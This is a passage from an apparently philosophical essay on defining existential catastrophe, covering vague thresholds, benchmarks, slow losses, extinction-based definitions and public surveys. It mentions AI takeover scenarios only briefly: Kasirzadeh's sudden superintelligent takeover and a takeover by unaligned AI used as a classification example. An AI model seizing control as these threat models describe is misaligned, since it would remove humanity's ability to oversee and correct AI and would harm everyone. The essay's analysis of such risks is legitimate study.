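But then the answer depends on which dates one compares, and over a long enough interval even the slowest decline counts as existential. At the rate Ord gives for the loss of distant galaxies, humanity would lose half its potential in about 3.5 billion years if nobody ever left the Earth. That is a very large loss, but it would be odd to call the whole period a catastrophe.

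### Slow catastrophes

Ord deliberately leaves out losses that come from many smaller failures, because he uses "catastrophe" in what he takes to be its usual sense, for one decisive event. He accepts that smaller failures could also produce a terrible future, such as one in which people spend all their time harming one another or never do anything worthwhile. His choice of definition doesn't make a gradual loss any less bad.

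He does include disasters with delayed effects. Climate change might not ruin civilization this century, but what people do this century might make later ruin almost unavoidable. In passages that Aird quotes in his post for Convergence Analysis, Ord dates the catastrophe to the "point of no return", when humanity loses its potential, even if the worst suffering comes much later.

This works well if there is a point of no return. If the chance of avoiding ruin falls from 90% to 2% within a few years, the catastrophe happens in those years. The eleven losses, each a fifth of the remaining value, have no obvious point of no return. The last one brings the total loss past 90%, but it removes only about 2% of the original value, less than any earlier loss.

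Aird goes further than Ord and says that humanity's potential could, at least in theory, disappear slowly or without anybody noticing. He mentions a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano in which the world goes wrong without people ever agreeing that it has. But a loss can go unnoticed without being gradual. In "Secret lock-in", hardly anyone notices that the regime has become permanent, though it may have happened in a day. Only a gradual loss is a problem for a threshold that people apply to one event at a time.

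*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts "decisive" risks from AI, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones. On the accumulative view, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock it could once have survived causes a permanent collapse. In the paper's scenario, set in 2040, manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have already made the world fragile. A cyberattack then shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, distrust prevents governments from cooperating, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

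Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's remark that an existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history" as an example of the conventional view. Yet this scenario fits Ord's definition fairly well. The cyberattack, or the collapse it sets off, is the decisive event. The earlier harms made it possible by causing weakness to build up, but the collapse itself can still be sudden.

The scenario is harder to fit into a definition based on expected value. Suppose each of eleven earlier harms reduced humanity's chance of a good future by a fifth. Only 8.6% of the original expected value remains when the cyberattack comes. The attack counts as an existential catastrophe because it destroys all of that remainder, but none of the earlier harms counts, even though together they caused over nine tenths of the loss.

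Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed and people recovered, and replies that the modern world is far more connected. In the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, an outbreak in one region disrupted lives and economies everywhere. This explains well how a collapse could spread worldwide. It doesn't explain why the survivors would never rebuild, and the collapse would be existential only if they never did.

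In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, describes a similar problem for decisions. Under the precautionary principle, roughly, people shouldn't choose a policy that is likely enough to cause very serious harm. Drawing on work by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Vredenburgh argues that each decision to release a slightly more advanced AI system may add too little risk to trigger the principle, even though the decisions together add a great deal.

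If a hundred decisions each carry an independent 1% risk of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A rule that forbids any decision with a risk above 5% would allow each of the hundred individually but forbid them as a set. Vredenburgh points out that the principle doesn't specify which set of choices to assess, just as a threshold for existential catastrophe doesn't specify which losses to add together.

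### When the last hope disappears

A threshold applied to single events can also count losses that look small. The regime with a 1% chance of escape reduced the expected value of the future from 50 to 0.5. If a second event later removes that chance, it destroys all the remaining expected value, which is only 1% of the original 50.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord count both events as existential catastrophes, which is hard to reconcile with Ord's later idea of a single decisive moment. If the takeover was "the point where we failed", as he puts it in *The Precipice*, humanity can hardly fail again when it loses its last chance.

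One could avoid counting the second event by always measuring losses against the original 50. The catastrophe would then happen once, when the total loss passes the threshold. The same method would count the eleven losses of a fifth as one catastrophe, since together they pass 50% at the fourth loss and 90% at the eleventh. But someone would have to choose the starting date, and later generations would have to keep using it however much their prospects had changed.

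Cotton-Barratt and Ord's answer is more useful to the people living under the regime, who can't recover the 49.5 units already lost and can protect only the remaining 0.5. That remainder may still be large, since a 1% chance of a billion good years has the same expected value as ten million good years.

The original benchmark is better for adding up humanity's losses over its history, because a small loss can look large when measured as a percentage of what was left.

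### Existential eucatastrophes

If people escape from the regime, the expected value rises from 0.5 back to 50, which makes the escape an existential eucatastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the chance of such an event "existential hope". Greaves suggests that the gain from such an event should be at least comparable to the expected value of the future beforehand, or perhaps many times as large.

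Any very unlikely step that was necessary for intelligent life to develop is a natural candidate. Before such a step, the future has little expected value because the step will probably never happen. Besides the origin of life, Greaves lists the origins of multicellular life and intelligence, and the industrial revolution. Possible future examples include settling space, human enhancement and advanced AI that turns out to be friendly.

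When prospects are already terrible, a very small improvement can count as a eucatastrophe. If the chance of escape under the regime rises from 1% to 2%, the expected value doubles from 0.5 to 1. This gain equals the entire previous expected value, so it meets Greaves's condition, though it restores only 1% of what the takeover destroyed. Requiring a gain of many times the existing value would exclude it.

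Missing such a gain can also be a loss. Suppose the future would be worth 100 if we settle space and 10 if we never do, and each has a 50% chance. The expected value is 55. Success would raise it by 45 and failure would lower it by 45, a change of about 82% either way. If the threshold is a 50% change in expected value, success could be a eucatastrophe and failure an existential catastrophe.

Never settling space may not be an event. Greaves says it is natural to count founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet as an event, and never founding one as a non-event. On this view, never settling space isn't an existential catastrophe, although a particular event that made settlement much less likely could be.

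This is a reasonable point about language, but the loss is just as large. If nobody settles space, the chance that anyone ever will may fall a little each century until the future's expected value has dropped from 55 to 10. As with the eleven losses of a fifth, this could happen without anything that people would call a catastrophe in any one century.

In the 50–50 case, anything that makes success more likely both reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. These are two descriptions of the same benefit, so adding them would count it twice. Cotton-Barratt and Ord associate existential hope with efforts to prepare the world for whatever obstacles may come. Greaves finds this connection unclear, because if the obstacles are further risks of existential catastrophe, preparing for them indirectly reduces existential risk.

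## Why does "drastically" have no exact boundary?

Bostrom's readers disagree about whether a drastic loss of the future's value starts at a tenth, a half or nine tenths. A dictionary definition won't settle this, because "drastic" is vague, like "tall" or "old". Philosophers usually call a word vague if it has borderline cases, where it neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Vagueness* gives the example of a man who is 180 cm tall. Some people would call him tall and others wouldn't, and no fact about his height shows who is right.

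A case can also be doubtful because people lack information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can calculate his body mass index or compare his weight with a chart for his height. If he would still be a doubtful case after every possible test, the doubt comes from the meaning of "obese", not from a lack of information about him. A permanent loss of 60% of the future's value can be doubtful because of the meaning of "drastically". Someone could know exactly what humanity had lost and still not know whether to call the loss drastic.

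### Drastic compared with what?

Like "tall", "drastic" depends on the comparison. A man of 185 cm would be tall among eighteenth-century Frenchmen but short among professional basketball players. Similarly, a 10% fall in a share price over a month is bad for shareholders, but a 10% fall in a country's population over a month is drastic.

This may be partly why Bensinger and Aird understand the same phrase so differently. A loss of a tenth is enormous compared with a loss of 0.1%, but fairly small compared with extinction. Experience doesn't help much either. People have met thousands of men of different heights, but nobody has ever watched a civilization lose part of a billion-year future. Borderline cases are especially common in unfamiliar situations like this, where people have never needed to work out when a word applies.

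Agreeing on what to compare losses with would narrow the dispute but not end it. Even compared with their countrymen at the time, some eighteenth-century Frenchmen were neither clearly tall nor clearly not tall. Likewise, people who compare every loss with extinction will probably agree that a 10% loss isn't drastic, but they may still be unsure about 60%.

### From 99% to 1%

Vague words lead to an old puzzle called the sorites paradox, after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of wheat doesn't make a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that isn't a heap into one. It seems to follow that even a million grains don't make a heap.

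The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) gives three conditions for a puzzle of this kind. The cases must form a series along the scale that decides whether the word applies, neighbouring cases must differ only slightly, and the word must be true of the first case and false of the last. Losses of the future's value meet these conditions:

- A permanent loss of 99% is drastic.
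- If a loss of 99% is drastic, so is a loss of 98%.
- If a loss of 98% is drastic, so is a loss of 97%.
- The same holds for each further step, down to: if a loss of 2% is drastic, so is a loss of 1%.
- Therefore, a loss of 1% is drastic.

Hardly anyone would accept the conclusion. Even Bensinger, who has the lowest threshold, claims only that a loss of 10% is enough. But it's hard to reject any of the 98 steps, because one percentage point doesn't seem enough to turn a drastic loss into one that isn't. The argument also works in reverse: if a 1% loss isn't drastic, then neither is a 2% loss, and so on up to 99%.

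A difference can matter enormously without affecting which word is correct, so the great value of a percentage point of the future is not a strong objection. A better objection is that the steps are unequal. Going from a 99% loss to a 98% loss doubles what survives, which might matter to someone who follows Ord in asking whether "very little remains". Smaller steps solve this problem. If each step is a hundredth of a percentage point, there are 9,800 of them, and the first raises the surviving share only from 1% to 1.01%.

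Suppose someone judges the losses one at a time, working down from 99%. They will stop saying "drastic" somewhere, perhaps at 57%. The philosopher Diana Raffman suggests that a person's standard shifts at that moment, so that they would now take back their last few answers. If so, they haven't found a boundary that already existed. Bostrom could go through the series and produce a number, but it would be weak evidence of what he meant in 2002.

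### Is a 60% loss drastic?

Mahtani (2018) lists three of the most popular theories of vagueness: the epistemic theory, supervaluationism and the degree theory of truth. Each implies something different about the claim that a 60% loss is drastic.

On the epistemic theory, a sharp line exists but nobody can know where it is. It might fall between a 57% loss and a 58% loss. A 60% loss would then be drastic, but anyone who said so would be right only by luck. Timothy Williamson, who defends this theory, thinks that the way people use a word determines where its line falls, but that the connection is too complicated for anyone to trace. If he is right, Bostrom's 2002 definition has an exact threshold that even Bostrom doesn't know. Supporters of the theory admit that it is counterintuitive. It is especially hard to believe here because people mostly use "drastic" about things like budgets and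 diets, and it's unclear how that usage could determine an exact percentage for the future of humanity.

Supervaluationists deny that "drastically" has a hidden exact boundary. They consider every acceptable way of making the word precise, and count a sentence as true if it is true on all of them and false if it is false on all of them. If the acceptable thresholds run from 50% to 90%, a 95% loss is drastic and a 40% loss is not. A 60% loss is drastic on some thresholds but not on others, so "a 60% loss is drastic" is neither true nor false.

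This suits Greaves's remark that 90% and 50% would both be reasonable. Oddly, though, supervaluationists have to accept that losses become drastic at some exact percentage, because that is true on every acceptable threshold, yet there is no particular percentage they would name. It's also unclear which thresholds are acceptable. If Bensinger's 10% is one of them, whether the 40% loss is drastic has no definite answer either. Philosophers call this lack of a clear boundary around the borderline cases higher-order vagueness.

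Degree theorists think that "a 60% loss is drastic" can be partly true. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calculates a score for "tall" by letting the threshold vary around 180 cm, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, and finding the probability that a man's height exceeds it. If the threshold for "drastic" varies around 70%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a 60% loss scores about 0.16 and an 80% loss about 0.84. A degree theorist could treat these scores as degrees of truth. Each one-point step down from 99% then lowers the degree of truth by at most about 0.04, which explains why every step looks safe although the conclusion is false.

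The weakness is that someone has to choose the numbers. If the threshold varies around 50% instead of 70%, the score of a 60% loss rises from 0.16 to 0.84.

All three theories allow that a 95% loss is drastic and a 1% loss isn't, but none provides a way to find out whether a 60% loss is an existential catastrophe. We can't choose between Greaves's two figures by thinking harder about the word "drastically".

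### What an exact threshold would leave unsettled

Replacing "drastic" with "more than 80%" would make the threshold precise, but everyone would still need a benchmark to measure the loss against, because the hypothetical coup exceeds 80% on one benchmark and falls short on another.

Two historians might also disagree about probabilities. If the future is worthless unless people escape from a regime, an 80% threshold makes the regime's takeover existential only if the chance of escape is below 20%. Historians who put that chance at 10% and 30% would therefore classify the takeover differently. More evidence might resolve their disagreement, but Greaves notes that the same evidence may make more than one set of probabilities reasonable. A takeover by unaligned AI could then count as an existential catastrophe on some of those sets but not on others.

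Disagreements about value can be just as large. Bostrom suggests that if helping wild animals is important enough, a technologically mature civilization that never helps them could count as a flawed realization. If people flourish in the future while wild animals go on suffering as they do now, one person might think that future falls 5% short of what was possible, and another might think 85%. They could agree on every fact about it and still disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe.

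Ord's definition doesn't settle such disputes. In a forum reply to Linch (2021), *How would you define "existential risk?"*, Aird wrote that Ord's definition works as if it contained a "pointer" to whatever moral theories people find plausible. People with different moral theories can therefore use the same definition and disagree about which catastrophes are existential.

Someone may also be unsure which moral theory is right. Bostrom would treat this much like uncertainty about facts, so a future counts as an existential risk if people reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to the view that the loss in the wild-animal case is 85%, and a 70% chance to the view that it is 5%. On Bostrom's approach, there is roughly a 30% risk that this future is an existential catastrophe. If the person instead averages the losses, the expected loss is 0.3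 × 85% + 0.7 × 5% = 29%, far below the threshold, so the future is not an existential catastrophe. Bostrom says it is an open question exactly how to account for moral uncertainty.

### Reasons to leave it vague

Greaves thinks it's desirable for the fraction to be "vague or arbitrary", because the concept of existential catastrophe is vague or arbitrary in the same way. This is a good argument if the aim is to describe a concept people already use. A definition with a threshold of exactly 73% would add a boundary that nobody who uses the term recognizes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about "noonish", which doesn't mean "within ten minutes of noon" or any other exact interval.

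However, a threshold can be arbitrary without being vague. A threshold of exactly 90% has no borderline cases, but it is arbitrary because 88% would have done nearly as well. Greaves's argument gives a reason to keep the general concept vague, but it doesn't count against choosing an exact figure for a particular purpose, as legislators do when they set the age of adulthood at eighteen.

Aird's defence is more practical. In his reply to Linch, he doubts that people's estimates of existential risk would change much if the threshold were 75% or 99%. He thinks the questions of what "potential" means and what it takes to lose it matter more.

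Whether the exact threshold matters depends on how many likely futures lie near it. The table gives two invented sets of probabilities.

| Share of the future's value lost | Futures far from the threshold | Futures spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10% | 82% | 30% |
| 10% to 75% | 1% | 25% |
| 75% to 99% | 2% | 30% |
| More than 99% | 15% | 15% |

In the first set, existential risk is 15% with a threshold of 99% and 17% with a threshold of 75%. Nobody can estimate these risks accurately enough for the difference to matter. In the second set, lowering the threshold from 99% to 75% triples the risk from 15% to 45%. Aird's defence therefore depends on something like the first set being right, but Forethought's *Against Maxipok* rejects the idea that most futures are either near-worthless or near-best.

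His defence also covers only thresholds of 75% and above. If Bensinger's 10% is a possible reading too, the risk in the second set could be as high as 70%.

Aird is right that the meaning of "potential" can change the answer, as the benchmarks for the coup show, but so can the threshold. The coup causes a 90% loss of expected value, so it is an existential catastrophe if the threshold is 75% but not if it is 99%.

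### Is "drastically curtail" just poetic?

Linch thinks Bostrom's definition points to something real but is "more than a bit vague". The phrase "drastically curtail" can still separate a 10% loss from a 0.1% loss, though LZ doubted this in the earlier discussion of Bensinger's survey and called the phrase poetic language. If a government said it had drastically curtailed its spending, people would accuse it of lying if the cut was 0.1%, but would argue about whether the word was fair if the cut was 10%.

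The criticism is much stronger for surveys. Two people could both accept the second set of probabilities in the table and still report very different risks. If one takes "drastically" to mean more than 10% and the other takes it to mean more than 99%, the first will report a risk of 70% and the second 15%. Their answers would suggest a profound disagreement about the future, when they differ only in how they define the word.

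LZ suggested that the survey should have asked about a reduction of more than a specific percentage, and Bensinger agreed that he would probably choose a phrasing like that. This would have solved the problem of the two respondents. LZ also suggested asking what fraction of the future's value people expected humanity to lose. That question doesn't require a threshold, but the answer would be the same for a 10% chance of losing everything as for a certain loss of 10%.

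Zach Stein-Perlman, who also replied to Linch, would rather talk about lost expected value than divide events into existential and non-existential. Stein-Perlman doubts that a precise definition would be useful but thinks it would have to be something like a fall in expected value of at least one standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible futures vary. Stein-Perlman wants to exclude the loss of a tiny remaining hope, which a fixed percentage would count.

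Before the invented coup, the future had a 60% chance of being worth 100 and a 40% chance of being worth nothing, so its expected value was 60 and its standard deviation was about 49. The coup destroyed 54, which is more than the standard deviation, so it passes the test. Afterwards, the expected value is 6 and the standard deviation is about 24. Losing the last 6 would be a loss of less than the standard deviation, so it doesn't count, as Stein-Perlman intends.

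But extinction can also fail the test. If the future worth 100 had only a 10% chance, the expected value would be 10 and the standard deviation 30. Extinction would then destroy only 10, which is less than one standard deviation. In two-outcome cases like this, extinction counts as existential only when the good future is at least as likely as the worthless one. This is a serious flaw, because extinction is the one event that every definition is supposed to include.

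In another reply, William Kiely proposes an absolute amount of value as the threshold and calls the amount arbitrary. Kiely assigns 10⁹ units to one year of experiences for the billion happiest people in 2020. By this standard, no existential catastrophe has occurred if humanity can still reach a future worth more than 10³⁰ units. This avoids calling a wonderful future a catastrophe just because a better one was possible.

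Kiely's number gives strange results whether the possible future is small or large. A billion people living that happily on Earth for a billion years would produce 10¹⁸ units, only a trillionth of the required amount. If humanity could never settle space, it might have been unable to reach the threshold however well it did. Bostrom's larger estimate allows for 10⁵⁴ years of life. If each year is worth one unit, an event could destroy all but a trillionth of a trillionth of that value without being an existential catastrophe.

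### Choosing a number anyway

Someone who sets the threshold at 90% is choosing a boundary for "drastically" rather than discovering one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a speaker can't make "child" literally mean anyone under eighteen just by intending it. Other people would take this as a special use of the word for a special purpose. A speaker who admits to using the word this way doesn't have to show that eighteen is the true boundary of childhood.

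Some thresholds are still better than others. A threshold is better if it is simple and useful, and if it classifies most of the clear cases as people already do. So 90% is better than 88.3%, and either is better than 2%, because few people would call a 2% loss drastic. But nothing in the meaning of "drastically" favours 90% over 85%.

An exact threshold lets people compare their estimates, as long as they also use the same benchmark. But losses don't suddenly become much worse at the threshold, since a loss of 90.1% is barely worse than a loss of 89.9%. An exact threshold also doesn't make losses easier to measure. Someone who thinks an event would destroy between 80% and 95% of the future's value can't say whether it would be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone agrees that the threshold is exactly 90%.

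## Could a definition avoid measuring value?

It's hard to say whether a disaster would destroy 80% or 95% of the future's value, but much easier to say whether it would leave anyone alive. Some writers therefore define existential risk as the risk of human extinction, which requires no estimate of value.

Definitions that don't measure value are as old as Bostrom's main one. Torres notes that Bostrom's 2002 paper also calls an existential risk one in which "humankind as a whole is imperiled", and that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge described it as a threat to the existence of our entire species. Torres calls the criteria of this kind of definition objective and the criteria of Bostrom's main definition normative. The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 also defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction,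 and uses a separate term, "global catastrophic risk", for events that would seriously harm civilization worldwide.

### Why extinction is attractive

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) recommends the extinction definition because people use the existing terms loosely. In one article, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio seems to treat "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. Any agreed definition would help make usage more consistent, but one based on extinction is easier to remember and apply than one based on losing a large fraction of expected value.

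Many newcomers already assume that existential risk means extinction risk, as Bensinger observed. In *Democratising Risk* (2024, first released as a paper in 2021), Cremer and Kemp complain that the media repeatedly report Ord's estimate of one in six as the chance of extinction. If existential risk meant extinction risk, journalists couldn't make this mistake, though Ord would have to give a different and presumably lower number.

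Another advantage is that people can estimate the chance of extinction without agreeing on how bad it would be. Torres distinguishes three positions on the ethics of extinction. On "equivalence" views, extinction is only as bad as the way it happens, so a painless and voluntary extinction might not be bad at all. On "further-loss" views, extinction is also bad because everything that would have come afterwards is lost. "Pro-extinctionists" think it would be better if there were no people. Supporters of all three could agree that humanity has, say, a 2% chance of dying out this century, but they couldn't agree on the chance of losing 90% of the future's value, because pro-extinctionists don't think the future has any positive value to lose.

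The review *Extinction of the human species* is an example of such research. It keeps as far as possible to the question "what could kill everyone, and how likely is it to happen?" and only briefly covers the ethical debates.

Greaves reports that Cotton-Barratt and Ord saw possible advantages in a purely descriptive definition, one that uses no evaluative concepts. For example, it might suit scientific settings that discourage explicit talk of value. Greaves isn't convinced, because people could use an evaluative concept to choose which events matter and then study each event in neutral terms. An engineer can work out how likely a dam is to burst without using the word "disaster", even if fear of a disaster prompted the study.

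Greaves also doubts that a descriptive definition would make moral disagreement easier to handle. People using a descriptive definition would agree about which events are existential catastrophes but disagree about how bad they are, whereas people using an evaluative one would agree that existential catastrophes are very bad but disagree about which events count. A descriptive definition still seems clearly better for estimating probabilities, because two estimates can be compared only if they are about the same events.

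### What counts as extinction?

Since humanity will eventually go extinct anyway, Greaves restricts the definition to premature extinction. But it isn't obvious that "premature" is descriptive. If it means "before humanity has achieved enough", the definition depends on value again. If it means "earlier than physics requires", the definition also covers a civilization that flourishes for a trillion years and then chooses to have no more children. Researchers can avoid the problem by asking about extinction before a set date, such as 2100. The date is arbitrary, but everyone can apply it in the same way.

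The definition also has to specify who must die out. If it specifies *Homo sapiens*, then harmless evolution into another species counts as an existential catastrophe. According to Greaves, the best version of the extinction definition is therefore the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". The wording is "Earth-originating" rather than "on Earth" because people might settle other planets before the Earth becomes uninhabitable.

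This version is harder to apply than the simple one. Torres asks how to classify a volcanic winter that lasts decades and kills all humans but not chimpanzees. Chimpanzees are sentient, and intelligent by some standards. If they are intelligent enough, the death of every human wouldn't be an existential catastrophe. If machines killed and replaced everyone, the answer would depend on whether the machines could feel anything, which might be very hard to find out.

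These changes to the definition also rest on moral judgments. Greaves includes intelligence and sentience because they make humans morally special, and leaves out location because it has no moral importance in itself. Someone who values the human species for its own sake would write a different definition. So even if the definition doesn't mention value, people with different values would disagree about how to write it.

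### Disasters with survivors

The main drawback of the extinction definition is that it leaves out permanent tyranny and collapse without recovery. Greaves adds the case of extreme climate change that permanently reduces the number of people the Earth can support without making humanity die out any sooner. If the population fell from 10 billion to 500 million and stayed there, 95% of future lives on Earth would be lost, but humanity would not be extinct.

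One possible reply is that many of these disasters do lead to premature extinction. Suppose a regime keeps humanity on Earth, where it dies out after a billion years, when it could have survived in space for a trillion. Humanity then loses 99.9% of the time it could have had. Most of the loss comes from dying out too early, so someone who studies only extinction can still count the regime as a cause of extinction.

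This makes the extinction definition broader than it looks, but it also places the catastrophe a billion years after the takeover. Cotton-Barratt and Ord devised their supervolcano example to show what is wrong with dating a catastrophe that way. The reply also fails for a tyranny that spreads through space and lasts as long as the stars, and it doesn't help anyone who thinks humanity would never have left Earth anyway.

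It is debatable whether a civilization that spreads through space and survives for as long as physics allows can have suffered an *existential* catastrophe. If it can, someone has to decide how far its welfare must fall short of what was possible, which is the threshold problem again. It may also be clearer to ask separately how long the future will last and how good it will be, since the two questions require very different evidence.

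This is a good objection to calling a space-faring civilization that achieves 40% of its possible value an existential catastrophe. It is much less persuasive if nearly everyone in that civilization is miserable. Then its size and long life make things worse, yet it would count as a success under a definition based only on survival. People can study a future's length and quality separately, but they have to combine the two when they decide what to prevent.

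### Adding collapse

A broader descriptive definition counts either extinction or the collapse of civilization as an existential catastrophe. It covers a nuclear war that leaves a few survivors living at subsistence level, and it is easy to explain to the public. But if every collapse counts, so does a dark age that ends after three hundred years, and it would be strange to include that but leave out a tyranny that lasts forever.

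If only permanent collapses count, the definition has to specify what counts as recovery. People have used "recovery" to mean anything from rebuilding industry to regaining the ability to settle space. If survivors kept farming and writing but never had electricity again, whether civilization had collapsed permanently would be as unclear as whether a 60% loss of value is drastic.

Even choosing what to count as civilization involves values. In Ord's book, as Cremer and Kemp read it, collapse means a permanent return to life without agriculture. They ask why someone who cares about virtue, freedom or equality should think a future without industry is so terrible. One answer is that people without medicine would lose many of their children, but this too is a claim about what makes a future bad.

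A definition could instead count people, for example by calling an event existential if it reduces the number of people who will ever live by 90%. This includes extinction, most permanent collapses and Greaves's climate case, and it doesn't mention value. However, it still needs a threshold and a benchmark, so it has most of the difficulties of a value-based definition. It also excludes a tyranny with a large population, which is one of the main cases that led people to adopt value-based definitions.

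### Whose values does the broader definition use?

Cremer and Kemp think the standard definitions depend on an unusual set of moral beliefs, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism (the view that exploring ways of living beyond the present human form is valuable), total utilitarianism (roughly, that people should maximize total well-being) and strong longtermism (roughly, that the best choice is often the one with the best expected effects on the far future). Beard and Torres give a similar account in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, in which the field grew first out of transhumanism and later longtermism.

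Few people hold all three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a broader group that includes utilitarians. A 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association found that 90% were men. Cremer and Kemp argue that it is risky to rely on one uncommon moral view when studying dangers to everybody, though they acknowledge that this doesn't show the beliefs are false.

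Cremer and Kemp think most people would reject some of the results of Bostrom's definition. It counts extinction in a nuclear war as an existential catastrophe, but also a billion years of fair and sustainable life on Earth without major technological progress. This is a strong objection to treating permanent stagnation as a class of existential catastrophe, as Bostrom does. But Cremer and Kemp go too far when they say that, for Bostrom, anything short of the "full exploitation of available matter" is a failure. He counts a civilization as a success if it realizes a reasonably large part of its potential.

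One reply is that people with different values can share an evaluative concept. A monk and a racing driver disagree about what makes a good life, but both understand what it means to ruin one and would agree about many cases. Similarly, a utilitarian and someone who cares mostly about equality can both ask whether an event would destroy most of what makes the future worth having. Both would probably agree that a permanent worldwide tyranny would do so. If the egalitarian thinks a billion fair and quiet years would be close to ideal, then those years are not a catastrophe by the egalitarian's values.

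This reply works for Ord's definition and for those based on expected value, but not for Bostrom's category of permanent stagnation, which he defines without referring to value. So the result that Cremer and Kemp find least acceptable comes from a descriptive part of Bostrom's definition.

Cremer and Kemp anticipate some of this. They accept that Ord's definition and the expected-value one are neutral in theory, but say that in practice people apply them using techno-utopian values, sometimes without noticing. They give Bostrom some credit for making his commitments explicit, since readers can then reject them. Their warning about how people use the definitions is fair, because an estimate of existential risk means little unless the person giving it says which futures they would count as ruined.

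Cremer and Kemp also object that Ord's plan is circular. He wants humanity to reduce existential risk to a very low level and only then hold a "Long Reflection", a patient discussion of what its potential is. They ask how anyone can recognize threats to humanity's potential before knowing what that potential is. They partly answer this by noting that almost nobody wants to live in a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike could rule out many futures that people might reasonably want. So people can recognize some threats without first knowing what humanity's potential is. But this doesn't help when people want incompatible things. For example, a transhumanist sees slowing down technology as a danger, while many others see it as a safety measure.

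Cremer and Kemp also ask how severe the destruction has to be, and how likely to be permanent, before a risk counts as existential. They argue that researchers must settle this before they can assess existential risk in a way that others could replicate. They would separate the scientific study of extinction and global catastrophes from the ethical questions of whether extinction is bad and which kinds of society are better than others. The second question would provide the basis for defining existential risk. Scientists could then work without a threshold, but philosophers would still have to find one.

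### What the public thinks of extinction

Cremer and Kemp want researchers to find out what ordinary people think about these questions. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. They adapted Parfit's comparison, asking people to rank no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first two outcomes or the last two. The researchers counted those who chose the last two as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

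One group read a version in which the victims were zebras. Another read one in which the catastrophe made people unable to have children instead of killing them. A third was reminded that humanity could have a long future if it survived, and a fourth was told that this future would be better than today "in every conceivable way". The table gives the percentage of each group that found extinction uniquely bad.

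| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic question | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not asked |
| Wonderful future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the increases over the basic question were statistically significant except the one for sterilization in the US sample. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people usually focus on the immediate deaths and suffering, and that many don't think about the distant future unless somebody mentions it. But people who work on reducing existential risk consistently found extinction uniquely bad.

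These results support Cremer and Kemp's claim that the field's priorities are unusual. But they don't favour the extinction definition. Most people who answered the basic question saw a bigger difference between no catastrophe and 80% dead than between 80% and 100% dead, and the extinction definition sets its threshold at the difference they thought was smaller. The answers about the wonderful future also suggest that many people agree with a central idea behind the value-based definitions, that the badness of extinction depends on how good the future would have been.

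The survey measured how bad people think extinction is, not what they take "existential risk" to mean. None of its three outcomes is a disaster that people survive but never recover from, so the answers don't show whether the public would put a permanent tyranny in the same category as extinction.

It's also unclear how firmly people hold these views. In an article of the same title, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), the researchers say that lay views on how bad extinction would be may be relatively unstable, partly because most people haven't thought much about it. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China, which found more stability on a related question. People wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction, but thought the chance of it would have to be around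 30% before it became the highest priority. Giving them reasons to change their minds had little effect. Perhaps people can easily come to see extinction as worse than they had thought without ranking it above everything else.

### Which cases each definition gives up

The table compares three descriptive definitions with one based on value. Its entries are based on the assumptions that chimpanzees don't count as intelligent life in the relevant sense and that the people in the second case have intelligent, sentient successors.

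| Case | Extinction of *Homo sapiens* | Premature end of intelligent, sentient life from Earth | The same, or permanent collapse | Loss of 90% of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People slowly evolve into a happier species | Yes | No | No | No |
| A few survivors live at subsistence level forever | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the future was likely to be much better |
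| Climate change permanently cuts the population by 95% | No | No | No | Yes, if value is proportional to population |
| A tyranny rules the world forever | No | No | No | Yes, if most lives are bad |
| Progress stops and life stays comfortable | No | No | No | Depends on what else was likely |

The descriptive definitions give a definite answer in every row, while the value-based one often requires a moral assumption first. But two of the descriptive definitions get both the tyranny and the subsistence case wrong, and the third gets the tyranny wrong.

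A definition could add the missing cases by defining an existential catastrophe as extinction, permanent collapse or permanent worldwide tyranny. Greaves describes this general method of replacing evaluative language with descriptions of the cases people think matter most. Such a list helps to focus attention, but someone with different beliefs may think it leaves out something important, such as the climate case. "Tyranny" is also partly evaluative. Replacing it with "a single government that nobody can remove" would avoid this, but the definition would then include a benevolent government.

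People could also use different definitions for different purposes, perhaps extinction or collapse when talking to the public and lost expected value in academic work. But numbers meant for one audience also reach others, as the misreporting of Ord's one-in-six estimate shows.

A simpler solution is to say "extinction risk" when one means extinction. That phrase is already clear, so redefining "existential risk" to mean the same thing would add nothing and would leave no common term for both extinction and disasters about as bad.

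## How much does the threshold change estimates of risk?

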